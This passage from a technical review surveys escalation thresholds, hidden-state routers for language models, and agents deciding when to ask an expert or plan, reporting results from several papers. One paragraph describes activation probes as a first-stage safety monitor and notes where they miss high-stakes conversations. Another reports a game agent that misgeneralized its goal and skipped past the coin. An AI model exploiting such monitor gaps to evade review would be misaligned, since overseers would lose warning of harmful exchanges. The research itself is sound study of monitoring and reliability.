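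The October abstract does not mention the router. Bouchard describes the router as a diagnostic baseline, not the strongest one available. Hidden states from the answering models might give a better early signal.

### Choosing a threshold on held-out data

The usual way to set a threshold is to run both models on a few hundred or more labelled inputs that were not used to train the score, add up the errors and the price of the escalations for each candidate threshold, and choose the threshold with the lowest total. De Pastor, for example, tried 103 candidates, including "always escalate" and "never escalate".

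A threshold chosen as the best of many on one set of inputs will usually do somewhat worse on others. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) therefore splits the labelled data, using one half to fit an error predictor and propose thresholds, and the other half to test them. If later inputs come from the same distribution, the method guarantees with a stated probability that the error risk stays below a chosen limit.

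Two-model cascades can also exceed their budget. In the October version of Bouchard's experiments, they did so on the test questions in 26% to 50% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The average overshoot was only 1.3% to 5.1% of the budget, but on TriviaQA a tenth of the cases exceeded it by more than 17%. The calibration and test questions were random halves of the same set, so these overshoots are due to chance alone.

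Setting a threshold for escalation is harder with agents, because escalating one step changes the steps that follow. *ReDAct* (2026) sets a threshold for handing single steps to a large model, using episodes that the small model completed alone. Once the large model takes some of the steps, the agent reaches different situations, and the small model's uncertainty follows a different distribution. The paper suggests adjusting the threshold during a trial run with escalation switched on.

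A threshold chosen for one model shouldn't be used for another. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) estimated the threshold implied by language models' own choices to act or escalate, and found that it differed by 25 percentage points between two sizes of Qwen3.5 and by 38 between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini. Telling the models the costs and letting them reason at length brought their decisions close to the best possible.

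### Why thresholds drift

A threshold can become wrong if the large model's price changes or if the scores come to imply a different p_S or p_L. If the large model becomes cheaper, more inputs are worth escalating. At a price of 0.01 instead of 0.1, even escalating the question about the obscure birth date has a positive net benefit. If the inputs get harder but the price stays the same and each score still implies the same p_S and p_L, the threshold remains right, but the total cost changes. In the earlier cost example, a rise in escalations from 40% to 60% raises the cascade's cost from 5 to 7.

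A change in what the score means is more dangerous. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, trained an image cascade on clean photographs and fixed its threshold at a confidence of 0.7. They then tested it on images increasingly degraded by blur or snow, for example.

| Image set | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, degraded | Escalated, clean | Escalated, degraded |
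|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 80–85% | 50.5% | 34–39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.4% | 51–59% | 78.7% | 59–62% |

As the images got worse, the small model became more confident, so the cascade passed fewer of them to the stronger model and made more errors. Its predictions also changed less from frame to frame, which an operator could mistake for reliability. Someone who monitored only compute use would have seen an improvement.

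Other tests by Mitra and colleagues distinguish this failure from a failure of the large model. With mild noise on CIFAR-10, the large model was right 84% of the time, against 67% for the small one, but the confidence score no longer identified the images worth escalating. A new threshold or a better signal could help in that case. With severe noise on CIFAR-100, both models were right less than 10% of the time, so p_L − p_S was close to zero and no escalation rule could have helped.

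The most direct remedy is to label some new inputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models, notes that these models' probabilities go out of date as spam patterns or users' requests change, often before accuracy falls much. It cites a result by Li and Yang that 50 labelled examples of the new inputs can restore most of the lost calibration. This corrects the estimate of p_S, but checking whether escalation is still worthwhile also requires running the large model on those examples.

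Without labels, a system can at least detect that its inputs have changed. *SHIFT-JEV* keeps a separate threshold for each known kind of input and uses distance from reference data to decide which one applies. If an input matches no known kind, or an alarm indicates a general change in the inputs, the system uses the more cautious of two tested thresholds. Predicting errors directly from distance worked less well, because some unfamiliar inputs were easy and some familiar-looking ones were hard.

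## Language-model routers that read hidden states

Bouchard's cascades and router relied on token probabilities and text embeddings. Other researchers have built systems that use hidden states to decide which model should answer a question or how much work it should do. These systems read the hidden states before, during or after the answer.

### Probes before and after the answer

Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*, combined a reading before the answer with one after it. They designed their system for organizations such as hospitals, which may have to keep data on their own hardware and so can't send hard questions to a commercial model. On a single device, Qwen3.5 4B either answers directly or reasons at length first. On a server, the system chooses among four sizes of Qwen3.5, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. It tries the options from cheapest to most expensive:

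1. The model processes the question, and a probe on the hidden state of the last prompt token estimates the chance that this option will answer correctly. If the estimate is below a skip threshold, the system moves on without generating anything.
2. Otherwise the model answers, and a second probe uses the hidden state of the last answer token to estimate the chance that the answer is right. If this is high enough, the system stops.
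3. If not, the system tries the next option. When the last option's answer also scores low, the system can pass the question to a person.

Both probes are logistic regressions on hidden states from a late layer (layer 32 in the 4B model). Alkiek and colleagues first fine-tuned each model so that these hidden states would predict correctness better. This changed the model's accuracy by at most 1.7 points. The table gives AUROCs for the 4B model's direct answers to two sets of medical exam questions (MedQA and MedMCQA) and a set of reasoning problems (BBH).

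| Signal | MedQA | MedMCQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that uses only the question's text | 0.540 | 0.573 | 0.714 |
| Prefill probe, before fine-tuning | 0.594 | 0.611 | 0.735 |
| Prefill probe, after fine-tuning | 0.639 | 0.655 | 0.762 |
| Answer probe, before fine-tuning | 0.716 | 0.680 | 0.752 |
| Answer probe, after fine-tuning | 0.840 | 0.759 | 0.914 |

The answer probe was better throughout and gained the most from fine-tuning. The prefill probe was weak on the medical questions, probably because answering them correctly depends on whether the model knows a particular fact.

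On the device, answering MedQA questions directly took 9.8 seconds and was right 78.8% of the time. Reasoning about every question took 81.0 seconds and was right 86.2% of the time. The system reached 85.7% in 33.0 seconds by reasoning about 29% of the questions. Randomly choosing which questions to reason about, with the same average time, would have given about 81.2%.

Two older cascades were slower and slightly less accurate. FrugalGPT, which scores the text of each answer with a small classifier, reached 85.6% in 70.6 seconds. Self-REF, which trains the model to write a confidence token after its answer, reached 84.5% in 45.0 seconds.

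Averaged over the three tests, the system was 0.8 points less accurate than always reasoning. Alkiek and colleagues report that it was 2.7 times faster, which is the average of the speed-ups on the three tests, but the total time fell by a factor of 2.3. The saving also depends on the model. On MedQA, reasoning with Gemma 4 took only 1.5 times as long as answering directly, and the average speed-up there was 1.1.

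The answer probe also did better than output probabilities at choosing which answers to withhold. When the device used the probe to choose 10% of BBH questions to pass to a person, it answered 4.9% of all the questions incorrectly, compared with 7.6% when it used the probability of the generated text.

### When the weaker early signal is worth using

The prefill probe did not help on the device. The skip threshold chosen using held-out questions was 0 for all three tasks, so the system always tried a direct answer first. The cost comparison in the previous section explains why, with time in place of money. Trying the faster option first saves time overall only if its probability of giving a good enough answer is higher than the time it takes divided by the time the next option takes.

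For MedQA on the device, that ratio is 9.8/81.0, or 0.12. Few questions have such a low chance of a correct direct answer, and the prefill probe isn't accurate enough to find them. On the server, the 2B model takes 5.8 seconds and the 4B model takes 9.8, so the ratio is 0.59. The 2B model is right only 45.6% of the time, so skipping it is usually better. The skip threshold selected for MedQA was 0.60, almost the same as the ratio.

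The next table compares accuracy and average time on the server.

| Method | MedQA | MedMCQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 2B model | 45.6% in 5.8 s | 47.1% in 4.1 s | 67.9% in 5.9 s |
| Only the 4B model | 78.8% in 9.8 s | 63.1% in 7.8 s | 82.8% in 5.7 s |
| Only the 27B model | 88.4% in 29.9 s | 74.7% in 22.9 s | 93.3% in 15.2 s |
| FrugalGPT | 69.4% in 11.4 s | 59.7% in 9.9 s | 71.4% in 6.8 s |
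| Self-REF | 69.7% in 11.4 s | 59.7% in 9.0 s | 71.9% in 7.3 s |
| Answer probe only | 75.5% in 13.3 s | 58.1% in 8.0 s | 89.1% in 11.8 s |
| Both probes | 81.8% in 11.6 s | 60.2% in 7.1 s | 91.3% in 8.1 s |

The system with both probes was 12 points more accurate than the older cascades on MedQA and about 20 points more accurate on BBH. But those cascades always ran the 2B model first, and the 4B model alone was faster and more accurate than either cascade on every task. A cascade that started with the 4B model would have been a harder test.

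Another baseline chooses at random between two model sizes for each question. The best such mix with the same average time as the system with both probes would answer about 79.7% of questions correctly on MedQA, 60.1% on MedMCQA and 85.5% on BBH. The probes therefore added about 2 points on MedQA, nothing on MedMCQA and about 6 on BBH, where the prefill probe was most accurate.

### Reading the answer as the model writes it

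In *Multi-Head Latent Control*, Ghasemabadi, Chen and colleagues (2026) left the model unchanged and trained two small networks on the hidden states of the tokens it generates. The first, the capability head, reads the last layer and estimates, from 0 to 1, how well the answer matches a reference answer. If the estimate is below 0.8, a larger model takes over. Otherwise the second, the resolution head, reads a middle layer and chooses whether to ask the user for more information, use a tool, decline, or answer directly.

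The largest savings came on AndroidWorld, where an agent carries out tasks on a phone and the system chooses a model at every step. Qwen3-VL 4B alone succeeded on 47% of tasks, the 32B version on 58%, and the two combined on 60%. The combination called the large model 300 times instead of 3,595 and cut its cost by 90.7%. With Qwen3.5 9B and 27B, the large model's cost fell by 85.8%, but success was 56%, compared with 59% for the large model alone. These figures exclude the cost of the small model, which ran at most steps.

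On six benchmarks of single questions, combining the two models cost 27% to 53% less than using the large model alone, and the average score was at most 3 points lower. One of them, ScreenSpot-Pro, requires locating items in screenshots of professional software. Qwen3.5 9B scored 47% on it, the 27B model 65%, and the combination 64% at about 60% of the large model's cost. Sending a random 60% of the questions to the large model would have scored about 58%.

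The comparison with other signals is less complete, because Ghasemabadi and colleagues did not test routers based on token probabilities or text embeddings. They did find that the average probability of the last 100 tokens was similar for right and wrong answers, while the capability head separated them much better. When they told the 9B model not to answer if it was unsure, it declined to answer only 4 of 1,581 ScreenSpot-Pro questions.

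By default, the system waits for the small model's complete answer before deciding, but it could decide earlier using separate heads trained on the first part of the answer. For a reasoning version of Qwen3-VL 4B, the average AUROC was 0.66 after 50 tokens, 0.80 after 200, 0.82 after 1,000 and 0.86 for the complete answer.

When the router decided after the small model's first 200 tokens, the average score was 0.65, almost the same as the 0.66 it reached with complete answers. Using the large model cost $9.38 with the early decision and $8.40 with complete answers, compared with $15.13 for using it on everything. Deciding early means the small model doesn't have to finish many long answers, but the paper doesn't measure how much this saves or how it affects latency.

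The resolution head raised Qwen3.5 4B's accuracy from 57.9% to 69.5% on When2Call, a benchmark for deciding when to use tools. However, the head, unlike the unaided model, had been trained on examples from this benchmark.

In another test, the capability head decided when to search the web for answers to TriviaQA questions. Qwen3-VL 32B searched 22 times on its own and 163 times with the head, and its score rose from 0.672 to 0.778. The arithmetic suggests that the score counts every search the model needed as a correct answer, so it measures the decision to search rather than the search results.

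### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

A deployed router also receives questions unlike those in its training data. Ghasemabadi and colleagues trained one capability head only on mathematics problems with images, and its AUROC on ScreenSpot-Pro was 0.62. A head trained on 120,000 varied examples scored 0.84. The varied examples included other tasks with screenshots, so the higher score is better evidence that relevant training data helps than that the head can handle new kinds of task.

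*Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison of signals. Its router runs the prompt through Llama 3.1 8B and averages the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens at each layer. It then takes a weighted average over the layers, from which a linear probe predicts whether Llama's answer will be good enough. If the probe predicts that it won't be, GPT-5 answers instead.

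The training data were 12,000 examples from three datasets, covering general instructions, mathematics and multiple-choice knowledge questions. The familiar tests came from the same datasets, and the unfamiliar tests came from other datasets on similar subjects. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Signal | Familiar tests | Unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states from all layers | 0.687 | 0.655 |
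| Text embedding | 0.595 | 0.552 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.573 | 0.548 |
| Difference between the top two probabilities | 0.520 | 0.497 |
| Entropy of the output probabilities | 0.490 | 0.513 |

Hidden states were clearly the best signal and worked almost as well on the unfamiliar tests. But the output-probability baselines were surprisingly weak. On MMLU, one of the familiar tests, entropy had an AUROC of 0.49, whereas Bouchard found a median of 0.77 for a similar score on the same benchmark. So the advantage of hidden states over a well-designed output score is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Wu and colleagues also ran each experiment only once.

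A probe needed training on related questions to do well on unfamiliar tests. When trained only on general instructions, it had an AUROC of 0.58 on MATH and 0.48 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Adding mathematics to the training data raised the AUROC on MATH to 0.73, but the AUROC on MMLU-Pro was still only 0.50. It rose to 0.61 after the researchers added knowledge questions. Adding new subjects did not make the probe worse on old ones, so collecting varied examples is a sensible precaution.

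A probe on the last layer alone averaged 0.54 on the familiar tests, while a plain average over all layers gave 0.68. Learning a weight for each layer instead added less than 0.01.

Higher AUROCs improved routing only modestly. When the router could send at most 25% to 30% of the questions to GPT-5, average accuracy was about 2 points higher with hidden states than with the best other signal. To close 85% to 95% of the gap between the two models, a router using hidden states still had to send an average of 81.5% of familiar questions to GPT-5, compared with 84.8% for semantic entropy and about 90% for a random choice.

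Label errors can also mislead a router. Wu and colleagues give the example of a question that asks which biome has cold winters and pine forests. Both models chose taiga and were marked wrong because the answer key says deciduous forests. The key is almost certainly wrong, and a probe trained on such labels would learn to treat easy questions as hard.

### Using one model's hidden states to predict another's success

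A router doesn't have to read the model whose success it predicts. *LLM Router* uses the prefill of one open model to estimate the chance of success for every model in a pool, including closed ones. The researchers tried layers in the upper half of the open model and chose the one where the hidden states for right and wrong answers were most separate:

J = ‖μ_right − μ_wrong‖² / (total variance of right answers + total variance of wrong answers)

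They compressed these hidden states and gave them to a small neural network with one output per model. The router then weighed each model's estimated chance of success against its price. The table compares this router's results with the best result from the text-only routers on each measure for each pool.

| Pool | AUROC, text | AUROC, hidden states | Gain over best single model, text | Gain, hidden states |
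|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 frontier models | 0.804 | 0.856 | 9.4 points | 10.9 points |
| 20 small models | 0.762 | 0.826 | 3.2 points | 4.2 points |
| 9 models of mixed size | 0.807 | 0.882 | 1.1 points | 1.2 points |

Hidden states predicted success much better, but the router's accuracy was only 0.1 to 1.5 points higher. In the mixed pool, all nine models answered the same 52.5% of the questions correctly and all failed on another 12.8%. Predicting the outcomes on these questions raises the AUROC but can't improve the choice of model. The cost advantage was larger. In the frontier pool, the router cost 74.3% less than the most expensive model, compared with 62.7% less for the most accurate text-based router. All the test questions came from the same benchmarks as the training questions, so the results do not show how the router handles new tasks.

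A model's success was often easier to predict from another model's hidden states than from its own. GPT-OSS-20B's own hidden states predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.886 for those of Qwen3.5 122B. This suggests that much of the signal reflects which inputs are difficult for many models, and that some models represent this difficulty better than others. On the frontier pool, AUROCs from the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 were at most 0.012 lower than those from the 122-billion-parameter version.

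Predicting which of two models will do better on a question is harder than predicting whether each will succeed. Alkiek and colleagues generated answers with all four sizes of Qwen3.5 and chose the one with the highest estimated chance of being right. On MedQA, the chosen answers were right 89.7% of the time, only 1.3 points more than the 27B model's alone, and the method took more than twice as long. Perfect selection among the four answers would have reached 95.3%. They had trained and calibrated each probe on one model size, so the estimates were not reliable enough to compare between sizes.

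Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, trained a classifier to identify the cases where escalation helps because the small model is wrong and the large one is right. They used Llama 2 13B and 70B on multiple-choice questions. After the small model had run, they applied its output layer to the hidden states at every layer to see how the probability of each option changed through the network. A separate text model with 86 million parameters estimated the large model's confidence from the question alone. The classifier, a random forest, combined this estimate with the small model's layer-by-layer probabilities.

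The table gives the cascade's accuracy, averaged over all escalation rates from 0% to 100%.

| Escalation signal | BoolQ | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.4% | 67.7% | 52.9% | 46.5% |
| Small model's maximum probability | 77.6% | 70.8% | 54.1% | 50.3% |
| Small model's layers | 78.9% | 71.6% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Layers and estimated large-model confidence | 78.4% | 72.2% | 55.4% | 51.7% |
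| Layers and actual large-model confidence | 78.3% | 72.2% | 55.9% | 52.8% |

The layer-by-layer probabilities helped on all four datasets, while the estimate of the large model's confidence helped on only two. That estimate predicted the large model's success with an AUROC of 0.72 on MMLU but 0.48 to 0.54 on the other three. Even the large model's actual confidence would have added little, except on MMLU and CommonsenseQA.

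Small differences in average accuracy can still mean useful savings in compute. On BoolQ, Warren and Dras's method matched the accuracy that the maximum-probability cascade reached by escalating 40% of the questions, but escalated only 15.1%. If compute is proportional to the number of parameters, it falls from 13 + 0.4 × 70 = 41 to 13 + 0.151 × 70 = 23.6, or by 42.5%. In the other comparisons, the saving was between 5.8% and 29.4%. The estimate of the large model's confidence was no better than guessing on BoolQ, so the largest saving probably came from the hidden layers.

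### Access to weights and the work of retraining

Commercial services usually return text, and sometimes a few probabilities, but not hidden states. A company that uses only such services can't probe the models that answer its questions. Running an open model alongside them, as *LLM Router* does, avoids this problem, but the operator still has to collect right and wrong answers from every commercial model.

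Replacing a model also means collecting new labels and training new probes, because the coordinates of the new model's hidden states have different meanings. Ghasemabadi and colleagues needed less than a day on one GPU to generate data and train both heads for a 9-billion-parameter model.

Labels can take more work to collect when a model reasons at length. Alkiek and colleagues ran every option on every training question. Reasoning for 81 seconds on each of the 10,178 MedQA training questions would take about 229 hours if the GPU handled them one at a time, though processing many at once would be much faster. On the server, they also had to fine-tune each model size separately. A text-based router also needs new labels for a new model, but it can keep the same text embeddings.

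### Activation probes as a first filter for monitoring

Hidden states can also help decide which conversations need a closer safety check. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers to recognize conversations in which the model's output could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The mean AUROC was above 0.91 on datasets unlike the artificial training examples, similar to that of separate language-model monitors with around 10 billion parameters. The probe needed about a million times less computation, because the model had already computed the hidden states while processing the conversation. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. McKenzie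 and colleagues therefore suggest using the probe as a first filter that sends the conversations with scores closest to the median, where it is least certain, to a larger monitor, and then averaging the two scores. With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the second monitor, checking 40% of conversations worked as well as using it to check all of them. The probe can make simple mistakes, such as flagging a message about collecting a food delivery because it mentioned emergency exit doors.

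## Agents that use internal features to ask for help or to plan

An agent has to decide at every step whether to act on its own, call an expert or spend time planning. Unlike a router's decisions on separate questions, each choice affects the situations the agent meets next. If the agent asks for help only when it is already in trouble, the help can therefore come too late.

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a fork and has a 50% chance of choosing the wrong corridor. Asking a supervisor takes one minute. A wrong turn wastes ten minutes, after which the robot has to ask anyway, so not asking at the fork delays the robot by an average of 0.5 × (10 + 1) = 5.5 minutes. A warning signal that rises only at the end of the wrong corridor would be accurate, but it would come after the ten minutes were lost.

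The escalation rule still applies if expected future rewards replace the chances of a correct answer. For an environment without randomness, the agent should ask when

[R(s, a_E) + γ·V(s_E)] − [R(s, a_N) + γ·V(s_N)] > c

Here a_E is the expert's action, a_N is the agent's own action, s_E and s_N are the states they lead to, and c is the penalty for asking. V is still the value of a state, but it now includes the penalties for any later requests. A score that estimates only whether the present action is a mistake leaves out both V terms.

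### Asking after the mistake

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right in the training levels but could be anywhere in the test levels, where the trained agent tended to jump over it and keep running right. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the agent has learned a goal that matches the intended one only during training.

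A second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places, served as the expert. The first agent handed a step to the expert whenever a warning score crossed a threshold, which the researchers set using the scores from the training levels. They ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared how often the agent reached the coin when each method handed over the same share of steps.

Five of the scores, including the highest action probability and the entropy, came from the agent's outputs. The agent did better using any of these five to decide when to ask for help than it did playing without help, and none of the five was significantly better than the others. But the agent asked mostly when it reached the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin, and seldom when the coin was in front of it.

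Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a learned distance detector. It trains a network g to map ordinary inputs close to a fixed centre m, and treats the distance from that centre as a sign of unfamiliarity:

score(x) = ‖g(x) − m‖²

This method clearly did better than the output scores when applied to the agent's last hidden state, but only slightly better when applied to the raw image, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. Neither version beat an agent that asked for help at random.

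Random requests work well here because they are spread over the whole level. If the agent asks for help at a random 20% of steps, the chance of at least one expert action in any stretch of ten steps is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The detector on hidden states also triggered requests throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between these requests and the appearance of the coin. Its advantage over the output scores may therefore have come from triggering requests earlier rather than from detecting what had changed.

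To see how much better an agent could do, they trained two more policies directly on the test levels to choose between the agent's action and the expert's. One took the raw image as input, and the other took only the agent's hidden state. Both did far better than every earlier method. The policy with the image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy with the hidden state asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

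Trinh and colleagues conclude that the hidden state doesn't represent the coin. This is plausible, since an agent that always runs right does just as well in training as one that looks for the coin. But the evidence is indirect, because a policy that does well by asking for help near ledges would gain little from a faint coin signal, even if the hidden state contained one. A probe trained to locate the coin would be a more direct test, and an earlier layer might still contain information that the last layer has lost.

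### YRC-Bench

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the study to 19 environments in a benchmark called YRC-Bench, short for "yield and request control". At each step, a coordination policy gives control to a novice or an expert, so control can return to the novice after the expert takes over.

Three of the environments are grid puzzles from MiniGrid, eleven are video games from Procgen, and five are robot-arm tasks from CLIPort. The test tasks differ from the training tasks in ways such as the size of a maze, the difficulty of a game's levels or the colours of the blocks to be stacked. The novice has mastered the training tasks. The expert is a separate agent trained on the test tasks or, in CLIPort, a rule-based program. The expert is not available until the test, so the coordination policy has to be trained without it.

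Each step that uses the expert subtracts α·R̄ from the agent's reward, where R̄ is the expert's average reward per step and α sets the size of the penalty. If the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, R̄ is 0.2. At α = 0.5, twenty steps of help subtract 20 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2 points. At α = 1, an agent that uses the expert at every step scores about zero. Each method's final score combines its results over several values of α.

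Choosing a threshold is difficult without access to the expert or the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulated the test by training a weaker novice on fewer tasks and using the real novice as the expert. They chose the threshold that worked best for this pair on the training tasks. The method requires a rough idea of how badly the real novice will do on the test tasks. They left out environments where they could not build a suitable weak novice.

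They compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies. No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random with a well-chosen probability was again among the strongest. Choosing the threshold on the real test instead of the simulated one helped very little in most environments. Replacing the methods with reinforcement learning on the test tasks brought large gains in ten of the 19. The main weakness was therefore the simple rules, which compare one score with one threshold, not how the threshold was chosen.

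The reinforcement-learning policies received different combinations of the raw observation, the novice's hidden features and its action probabilities. In 15 environments, policies that received the raw observation did better than those that received only the novice's hidden features or action probabilities. Among the simple rules, scores based on the novice's logits significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments, mostly in Procgen and CLIPort.

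The counts of 15 and ten come from the February 2025 version. A revised version appeared in a journal that November as *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Its abstract still mentions the simulated test and the method of locating a weakness by replacing one component at a time, but it mentions neither comparison, so both counts are best cited from the February version.

The results from the ten environments also don't show how well distance works in general, because Deep SVDD is only one detector and the benchmark did not include the Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distances. In Trinh and colleagues' version of CoinRun, Deep SVDD on hidden states did better than the output scores. The February paper suggests that output scores are often good enough when a change affects the novice's behaviour more than it affects how the surroundings look.

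### Why a policy's features may lack usable uncertainty

Danesh and colleagues infer from the 15 environments that a novice trained only to do its tasks alone doesn't acquire uncertainty information that is easy to extract. One likely reason is that training rewards the novice for good actions, not for representing when its actions will be bad, and by the end of training it makes few mistakes. Judging by the coin example, feature collapse may be another reason, since the network can drop any detail that doesn't affect the reward in training.

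The information may also be present in the hidden features but hard to learn from the available feedback. Correctness probes for language models learn from thousands of answers, each marked right or wrong. A coordination policy learns from the rewards of whole episodes, which don't directly show whether a particular request for help was useful. A probe trained to identify individual steps where the novice's action was worse than the expert's might extract more information from the same features.

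Raw observations had an advantage in that comparison that they would lose in ordinary use, because the policies practised on the test tasks with the real expert. The policies could learn where the novice tends to fail, much as the CoinRun policy learned about ledges, so they didn't need a general sign of unfamiliarity. Danesh and colleagues therefore recommend raw observations for agents that continue learning after deployment, unless the observations are hard to model and the hidden features are rich. The result provides little evidence about agents that have never seen the new tasks.

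### Choosing when to plan

In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) use a second policy to supervise the fast policy of an agent that can also plan. The supervising policy doesn't use hidden states. It receives an uncertainty score, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, along with the recent history of all three. They deliberately left out the raw observation, arguing that if the fast policy is unreliable in unfamiliar states, a second network that reads the same states will be unreliable there too.

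The fast policy is an ensemble of four networks trained to imitate a planner on half of the tasks. For continuous actions, the uncertainty score is the variance across the networks' proposed actions, summed over the action's coordinates. For discrete actions, it is the entropy of the networks' averaged probabilities.

The entropy can't distinguish disagreement between the networks from uncertainty they share. If two networks give "left" a probability of 1 and the other two give "right" a probability of 1, each action has an average probability of 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69. The entropy is also 0.69 if all four networks agree on a probability of 0.5 for each action.

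At each decision, the supervising policy chooses one fast action or a short, medium or long plan, which the agent then carries out to the end. Every action takes one unit of time, and planning k steps ahead takes a further 0.5k. Ten fast actions take 10 units, while making and carrying out a ten-step plan takes 15. Reinforcement learning trains the supervising policy to reach the goal in the least total time. The table shows the average time per episode, with the best of the three plan lengths chosen separately for each task.

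| Task | Always fast | Always plan, best length | Learned choice | Learned choice without uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes onto targets | 133.0 | 44.7 | 24.3 | 73.9 |
| Fetching a key and opening a door | 135.2 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Moving a robot arm around obstacles | 132.4 | 30.0 | 12.2 | 16.1 |
| Finding a way through a maze | 56.2 | 24.5 | 19.3 | 25.0 |
| Moving freely to a target | 140.8 | 41.2 | 39.6 | 41.2 |

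The learned choice was fastest on all five tasks. Without the uncertainty score, it beat the best fixed plan only with the robot arm. The score mattered most in box pushing, where a box in the wrong corner can make the task impossible.

History was just as important there. Without it, the average time for box pushing rose to 110.7. Unlike a single reading, a few consecutive ones can show whether the agent is making progress or is stuck. The other inputs mattered less, and box pushing was even faster without the distance to the goal.

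The supervising policy also adapted to changes in the fast policy. In three of the environments, Labiosa and Hanna continued training the fast networks on the plans the agent had requested. The networks' uncertainty fell, and the agent gradually stopped planning. When the penalty for planning increased, the agent planned less often but kept roughly the same mix of short, medium and long plans, so it had apparently learned more about when to plan than about how far ahead to plan.

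These conditions were easier than those of YRC-Bench. The supervising policy practised on tasks unfamiliar to the fast policy, and the planner had a perfect model of the environment. The alternatives in the table are all fixed strategies, so the results don't show how much better the learned policy is than random planning or a simple threshold on uncertainty. Random requests were hard to beat in both studies on asking for help.

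### A cascade of two world models

Real planners often have to use learned world models, and a larger model doesn't always lead to better actions. De Pastor tested whether a smaller model's prediction can show when a larger one would lead to a better action. In the main test, a simulated robot pushes a block towards a target, with five candidate actions in each situation. Both models start from image features computed by DINOv2, a pre-trained image network, and predict where each action will leave the block. The smaller model has about 99,000 parameters and the larger about 592,000.

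Normally, one sees the result only of the action that was taken. De Pastor reset the simulator to the same state before each of the five candidates and ran them all. This gives the exact regret of a model's choice, which is the loss from its chosen action minus the loss from the best one:

regret = loss(chosen action) − minimum loss over the five actions

If the five actions have losses of 0.10, 0.14, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.35, and the smaller model chooses the second, its regret is 0.04. If the larger model chooses the first, using it reduces the regret by 0.04. Averaged over 39 versions of the task, the smaller model made the better choice in 45% of states and the larger one in 55%.

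A small network learned to predict this difference from the task and the smaller model's predicted outcomes, so it could only run after the smaller model. De Pastor later trained a second router on the task, the current image features and the five actions, which are all available before either model runs. Both routers had 65 inputs, and the comparison did not count the computation needed to produce the second router's image features. De Pastor finalized both routers and the analysis before generating the 1,600 states used to compare them.

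Each decision's penalty is its regret plus 0.002 per millisecond taken. The first three rows below come from an earlier set of 1,600 states, and the last two from the new set.

| Method | Regret | Time (ms) | Cost | Used the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model only | 0.0341 | 0.281 | 0.0347 | 0% |
| Larger model only | 0.0322 | 0.364 | 0.0330 | 100% |
| Router with the smaller model's prediction | 0.0291 | 0.651 | 0.0304 | 42% |
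| The same router, new states | 0.0285 | 0.664 | 0.0298 | 47% |
| Router with current image features, new states | 0.0311 | 0.630 | 0.0324 | 66% |

On the new states, the router with the prediction had a cost 0.0025 (about 8%) lower, with a 95% interval from 0.0022 to 0.0029. It used the larger model less often and chose better when to use it. The other router also received the kind of image features and the actions from which the smaller model computes its predictions, but in compressed form. The prediction had already turned them into an estimate of where the block would end up, which is closer to what the decision depends on. A larger router, or one with better image features, might have narrowed the gap.

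The smaller model's confidence was a poor substitute for the learned router. On the first set of states, de Pastor also tried escalating according to the margin in the smaller model's scores, using the larger model as often as the router did. The cost was 0.0033 higher than with the router, only slightly better than escalating at random, which was 0.0036 higher. This would be expected if the cases where the smaller model is uncertain are not reliably the ones where the larger model does better, though de Pastor notes that the result doesn't prove this explanation.

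The improved decisions did not save time. Even if the router took no time, the cascade would take 0.281 + 0.42 × 0.364 = 0.434 ms, compared with 0.364 ms for the larger model alone. At these speeds, such a cascade would save time only if it escalated fewer than 23% of inputs, and this one escalated 42%. The reported times also imply that routing took about 0.2 ms, more than half as long as the larger model. The cascade had a lower total penalty than both single models only when the penalty per millisecond was small. It was still slightly ahead at 0.01 per millisecond, but behind at 0.025.

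A second simulation, with 12,000 states and different physics, gave a similar result. Regret fell from 0.0273 for the better single model to 0.0231 with the router, while the time rose from 1.10 to 1.32 ms. Here the router also received a description of the type of situation, so the test doesn't isolate the value of the prediction.

Image features available before either model runs make it unnecessary to run both, but they were worse at identifying the cases in which the larger model helps. Without the routing overhead, the rival router would have averaged about 0.34 ms, slightly less than the larger model alone. In a system with much larger models, the router's own time would hardly matter, and an early signal could save more time. Using the prediction would then have to improve decisions enough to justify running the smaller model in full. The experiment tested only single decisions, so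 it doesn't show whether the gains would build up over a whole task.

### Correcting an action instead of asking

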